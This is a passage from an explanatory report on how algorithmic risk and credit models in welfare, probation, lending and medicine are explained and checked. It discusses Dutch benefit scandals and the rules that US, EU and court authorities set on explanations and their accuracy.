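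The readable formula helped outsiders examine the model, and reporters could use it to score an invented applicant. But the formula did not include nationality, so its curves could not show the bias. Finding the bias required results for each group, which were available only after investigators had checked the flagged applications. To get these figures, Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them on the confidential data and returned totals. When the city ran the tests, it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

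### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's manager said the team could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The case supports a favourable view of the city, which tested its model on real applications, disclosed the code and stopped when the results were poor. It had also planned human checks, so a flag did not decide anyone's application. Critics such as Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, think it should never have started the project, because correcting one bias leaves others that are harder to find, such as bias against migrant women in certain districts.

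Stopping the Smart Check pilot did not make the process fair, since the city went back to relying on the caseworkers whose bias it had measured. The tool's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that it treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do.

### What reasons could have changed in the childcare-benefits scandal

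The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare-benefit applications for checks from April 2013 to July 2020. The model gave people with low incomes higher risk scores (NL Times, *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, 2021). Amnesty International researchers found that it also used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

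A Dutch official had to review each high-risk childcare benefit application by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) notes that the official received no information about why the score was high. The official therefore had to look for something wrong without knowing what had raised suspicion, whereas Allegheny's screeners look up a family's history to answer a specific question about a child's safety.

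If the screen had shown accurate reasons for a score, such as "not a Dutch citizen", an official or a parent's lawyer might have challenged the use of nationality years earlier. A parent could also have corrected a wrong entry, such as an income figure. But a supervisor could have found the nationality input from a list of the model's inputs, without explanations of individual scores.

Giving officials other reasons for a check might have made matters worse. Parents with low incomes get larger childcare benefits, so an official might have seen "low income" as a sensible ground for a check and become more suspicious of the family. Lay people in the dermatology experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came with a plausible rationale.

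Even a perfect explanation of the model would not have softened the treatment of families after the check. Amnesty International describes an incentive for the authority to recover as much money as possible. BTW Media summarises a 2024 parliamentary inquiry that blamed political pressure to enforce the rules strictly, laws that left officials little discretion, and courts that upheld harsh decisions.

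The number of victims is disputed. The reporters on the Amsterdam case put it at nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) describes a newspaper investigation in which insiders said that at least 20,000 people had received €30,000 or more without being real victims. This dispute is about the compensation scheme and does not make the model's use of nationality acceptable, but it makes it harder to estimate how much harm came from the model rather than the rest of the process.

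### Swapped formulas in Dutch probation

Dutch probation officers used OxRec to estimate the risk that a suspect or offender would commit another crime. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reports in its audit *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) that two of the tool's formulas had been swapped, so the software applied the formula for prisoners to suspects and vice versa. The inspectorate calculated that this led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations. The service paused the tool in February 2026.

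The inspectorate also criticised the use of old data on Swedish prisoners. Seena Fazel, one of the original developers, told NL Times (2026) that his team had revised the model for the Dutch population and had no part in the faulty installation. Both sides therefore agree that the installed software had errors, but they disagree about whether the underlying model was out of date.

A list of reasons for a suspect's score might not have exposed the swap, because it would have accurately described the wrong formula, and factors such as past convictions would still have looked reasonable. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, officers had to explain in their advice to the court how their judgment matched or differed from the tool's score. Running a few cases with known correct scores through the installed software would have been a better safeguard.

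### How agencies shape their own data

In all these benefit and child-protection systems, the agency had chosen whom to investigate, so its records are not a random sample of the people the model will score. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the Allegheny model as predicting whether an investigation will end in a child's removal from home, which is unknown for reports that staff closed without investigating. In the Dutch city of Rotterdam, developers trained a welfare model on 12,707 past investigations and used it to rank about 30,000 recipients, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city paused the model in 2021 after auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them.

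Using a model and changing the rules both also affect later records. If a city stops penalising small paperwork errors, an application that counted as "investigation-worthy" last year may not count this year, but the model would still give it the same score for the same reasons.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience supports this claim for systems in live use, because the bias in the pilot differed from the bias in the tests. But an agency can limit the harm if it scores new applications and checks the results before acting on the scores.

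### Which cases become known

Published cases overstate how often public systems fail, because reporters and inspectors follow up scandals and complaints but seldom look closely at a model that works adequately. They can also overstate success. The Allegheny tool has favourable evaluations partly because the county opened its records to researchers, which an agency with a poor system has little reason to do. These cases therefore cannot show what share of public systems work well.

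Comparisons between a model and the process it replaced are even rarer. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers' errors beforehand, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced their initial screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, produced a more informative study of checks on student grants by examining the risk profile and the staff's manual selection separately, so readers can see where a disparity arises. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

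## What laws, courts and supervisors require

US lenders must give refused applicants reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered, but no federal rule sets a test for the software that picks those reasons. Most other laws and rulings on decision support require only an explanation that people can understand or that helps them contest a decision.

### Accurate reasons for a refused loan

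The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of the regulation on refusals, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The reasons for a refusal must be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant scored too low or fell short of its internal standards.

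The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the CFPB's example of the age of the applicant's car. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender that edited its reasons without changing its model, as the developers of the Shanghai insulin software did, could be hiding the real reason, which the regulation forbids.

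Many lending decisions combine a score with a person's judgement, and the reasons given for a refusal must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the refusal letter must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the letter must give reasons from both the score and the officer's judgement. Rerunning the model lets a tester check the reasons that came from the score, but not those that came from the officer.

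Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so they don't replace the reasons for refusal, and applicants can receive both lists in one letter.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars about applying these rules to complex models. According to ABA Banking Journal (2022), Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with lenders that rely on the checklist in the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

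Lenders' legal duty did not change when the CFPB withdrew its guidance. The bureau's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents together, criticised none of them individually, and left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged. NCLC writes for lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in playing down the withdrawal, but the accuracy requirement is still in the official interpretation. A lender with an opaque model therefore has no new excuse. But it has less reason to expect the CFPB to act, because the bureau announced that it was reducing enforcement and leaving more of it to others.

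### Who checks a lender's reasons

The CFPB now examines far fewer companies. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, cites a media report that the bureau expected to carry out fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all remotely. The bureau averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024. The two counts may cover different activities, but that can't explain the whole drop. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce the law, and banking regulators are responsible for banks with $10 billion or less in assets.

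Refused applicants can sue a lender that breaks the rules for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, according to *§ 1691e. Civil liability*, LegalFix's copy of the statute. In a class action, total punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If 20,000 people received false reasons and won, they would get at most $25 each in punitive damages. Actual damages have no such limit, but an applicant would have to prove the loss the false reason caused.

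Applicants would also struggle to discover that the reason a lender gave was false. Someone told that their debts were too high might suspect this if they paid them off and were refused again, but their credit file or the model could have changed in the meantime. To prove the reason false, they would need access to the model that made the original decision, and probably an expert to run it.

Regulators can also check for discrimination without relying on explanations, by comparing refusal rates between groups, but this check has become weaker in the US. It looks for disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others even if the lender did not intend it. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) reports that an amendment to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, provides that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's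 *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use such statistical analyses under ECOA. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, so a lender that disguised a race-based model to fool LIME or SHAP would still break the law. But a table of outcomes by group is the easiest way to notice such a disguise, and the CFPB now has less reason to ask for one.

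Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company can decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Customers can find a wrong entry in the data, but a list of several hundred inputs doesn't show which ones mattered, so applicants will still depend on the federal refusal letter to learn that.

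### What bank supervisors ask for

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a bank should check whether a model's design is sound. If examining the underlying theory is impractical, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

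The guidance doesn't define interpretability measures or call for evidence that they are faithful, so a bank could cite a SHAP chart in support of its model without testing the chart. The guidance is mainly about protecting banks, since it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under this definition, a false reason in a refusal letter matters if it exposes the bank to lawsuits or fines, regardless of the harm to the applicant.

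SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

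SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI. If a bank uses SHAP to calculate its reasons for denying credit and a language model to turn them into a letter, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. The language model could change "length of credit history" into "too few accounts", and Regulation B would still make the bank responsible for the letter.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is a recent executive order's term for the technology. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it creates no new expectations for banks and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for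 examiners* (2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

Under this framework, a bank may classify the risk of a use partly by how much human oversight it has, so it matters whether the overseers catch errors. The professional fraud analysts did not make significantly better decisions when they had explanations as well as the score than with the score alone. A bank would therefore need results from its own staff before it counted their review as a strong safeguard.

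### Europe's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these provisions in two cases about credit scoring.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did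 not know how the score was calculated.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Providing a complex formula does not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

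An explanation of what would have changed the result can differ from a US refusal letter even if both are faithful. The applicant in the earlier lending example uses 90 percent of their credit and has one year of history. If the lender accepts risks of up to 9 percent, the applicant is refused, and short history is the main reason when they are compared with the applicant who only just passes. But ten years of history would lower the risk only to 10 percent, still too high, while cutting credit use to 30 percent would lower it to 6 percent. A US letter could therefore list short history first, while the other explanation would point to credit use.

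The court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. National law can't exclude all trade secrets from the right of access in advance. This procedure gives an outsider a chance to compare the explanation with the system behind it. In the US, a refused applicant would normally have to sue to get that chance. But the authority doesn't have to run the model, and an official who only reads a description of it could miss an unfaithful explanation.

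The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring of individuals and software that decides who gets public benefits. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. Article 86 gives someone harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, as much medical software is.

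The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the proposed delay also covered the classification rules.

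### Software that a clinician can check

In the US, developers of medical software can sometimes avoid regulation by having the software explain its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before sale. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if it provides good heatmaps to explain its output.

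The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, how its logic works and how they validated it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual patient data. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the test, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendation. A warning that sepsis will begin within four hours would probably fail for this reason. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to regulate software merely because it recommends a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate.

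Under this test, the clinician must be able to evaluate the recommendation, but the stated basis doesn't have to be what produced it. If a language model recommends a drug and cites a treatment guideline, a doctor can read the guideline and decide whether it supports the drug, even if the model chose the drug for another reason. A sound argument helps the doctor do this more than an accurate account of the model's reasoning would if that reasoning were poor.

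But clinicians who can review the basis may still review it poorly. The physicians in the citation experiment had this opportunity, and they still often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The experiment was small, but it gives the FDA a reason to ask developers for evidence that clinicians catch errors, as well as a description of what appears on the screen.

If a patient is harmed, the doctor usually remains responsible for the decision. The test under US malpractice law is whether a reasonably careful doctor would have acted the same way in the same circumstances. A doctor can therefore be liable for following wrong advice that a careful colleague would have questioned, or for ignoring correct advice that a careful colleague would have followed. Few courts have applied this standard to AI advice. The software's log could help either side, since a heatmap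 centred on a chest tube might show that the doctor had a warning, while a convincing rationale might make the mistake look reasonable.

Hospitals can be liable for choosing or maintaining software badly, and manufacturers for selling a defective product. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly include software. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely, so a manufacturer that can't explain its own model bears more of the risk.

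### Public bodies in court

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The state did not publish the risk model or its indicators, and it did not notify everyone who was flagged. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The judges did not have the information to determine whether its flags were accurate.

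Transparency would have made a check possible, but someone would still have had to carry it out, as Amsterdam did when it compared its welfare model's results between groups.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, although the manufacturer kept the formula secret. Eric Loomis, who had received a six-year prison sentence, argued that he could not challenge his score without knowing how the software had calculated it. The court replied that he could check the answers he had given and the public records used for the score. It also required that judges receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights, and forbade them to let the score determine the sentence.

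Checking the inputs would catch a mistyped record, but not an error in the formula. It also wouldn't show a defendant which factors had raised the score. Every judge gets the same warning, so it can't help identify which scores are wrong.

In 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to take a due-process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were correct. The school district had rated them by their pupils' test results, using a company's secret formula, and treated low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings from the information available. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not verify.

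The two US rulings differ partly because the scores had different roles. The Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several, while a Houston teacher could lose their job over a low rating alone. Neither ruling settles the law nationally, because the Wisconsin decision binds only that state's courts and the Houston judge ruled before a trial that never took place. But the Houston judge came closest to requiring a test of accuracy, since being able to recalculate a rating is a much stronger check than reading a list of factors.

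### The fields compared

| Field | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Who can check its accuracy | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lending | Refused applicant | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Regulators, or a court if the applicant sues | Damages |
| US bank supervision | The bank's own reviewers and examiners | Evidence that the model is sound, with no set method | The bank's validators and examiners | Supervisory action over legal violations or unsafe practices |
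| Automated decisions under the GDPR | Person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | Data-protection authority or court | Disclosure, human review or compensation |
| US clinical software exempt from FDA review | Clinician | A basis for the recommendation that the clinician can review | The clinician | Malpractice or product liability claim |
| Public bodies | Person affected, or the court | Enough to contest the decision, by standards that vary between courts | The court, often with an expert | An end to the system's use, or a new decision |

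Of the rules in the table, only US lending law and the GDPR require a description of what the system actually did. Neither prescribes a deletion test, a comparison with randomly chosen factors or an acceptable error rate.

### Reasons for contesting a decision

There is a serious argument that an explanation of software should satisfy the law if it lets the person affected contest the result. When an appeal court reviews a decision by a judge or official, it asks whether the stated reasons justify the outcome, and overturns the decision if they don't. It doesn't investigate what went on in the decision-maker's head. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly for this purpose, because these explanations give people grounds for a challenge without revealing how the model works.

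The argument is strongest when someone can decide the case afresh. If a caseworker investigates a family and records evidence of neglect, the parents can dispute that evidence, and a court can judge it without knowing why the screening score was high. The same applies to a doctor who can justify a treatment from the patient's test results.

When a model's score decides the outcome, a stated reason helps an applicant challenge the decision only if it names something that could have changed the result, or contributed to it alongside other factors. Suppose a lender blames an applicant's debts for a refusal, but its model relied on length of residence. The applicant proves that the debt figure was wrong, and the lender corrects it and reruns the model, but the answer is still no because the debt figure had no effect. A lender can test a reason by changing the entries it names and rerunning the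 model.

Individual challenges also can't uncover every fault. The Dutch probation software scored suspects with the formula for prisoners. A suspect could have checked every entry, found them all correct and had no reason to complain. Only someone with access to the installed software could have found the error.
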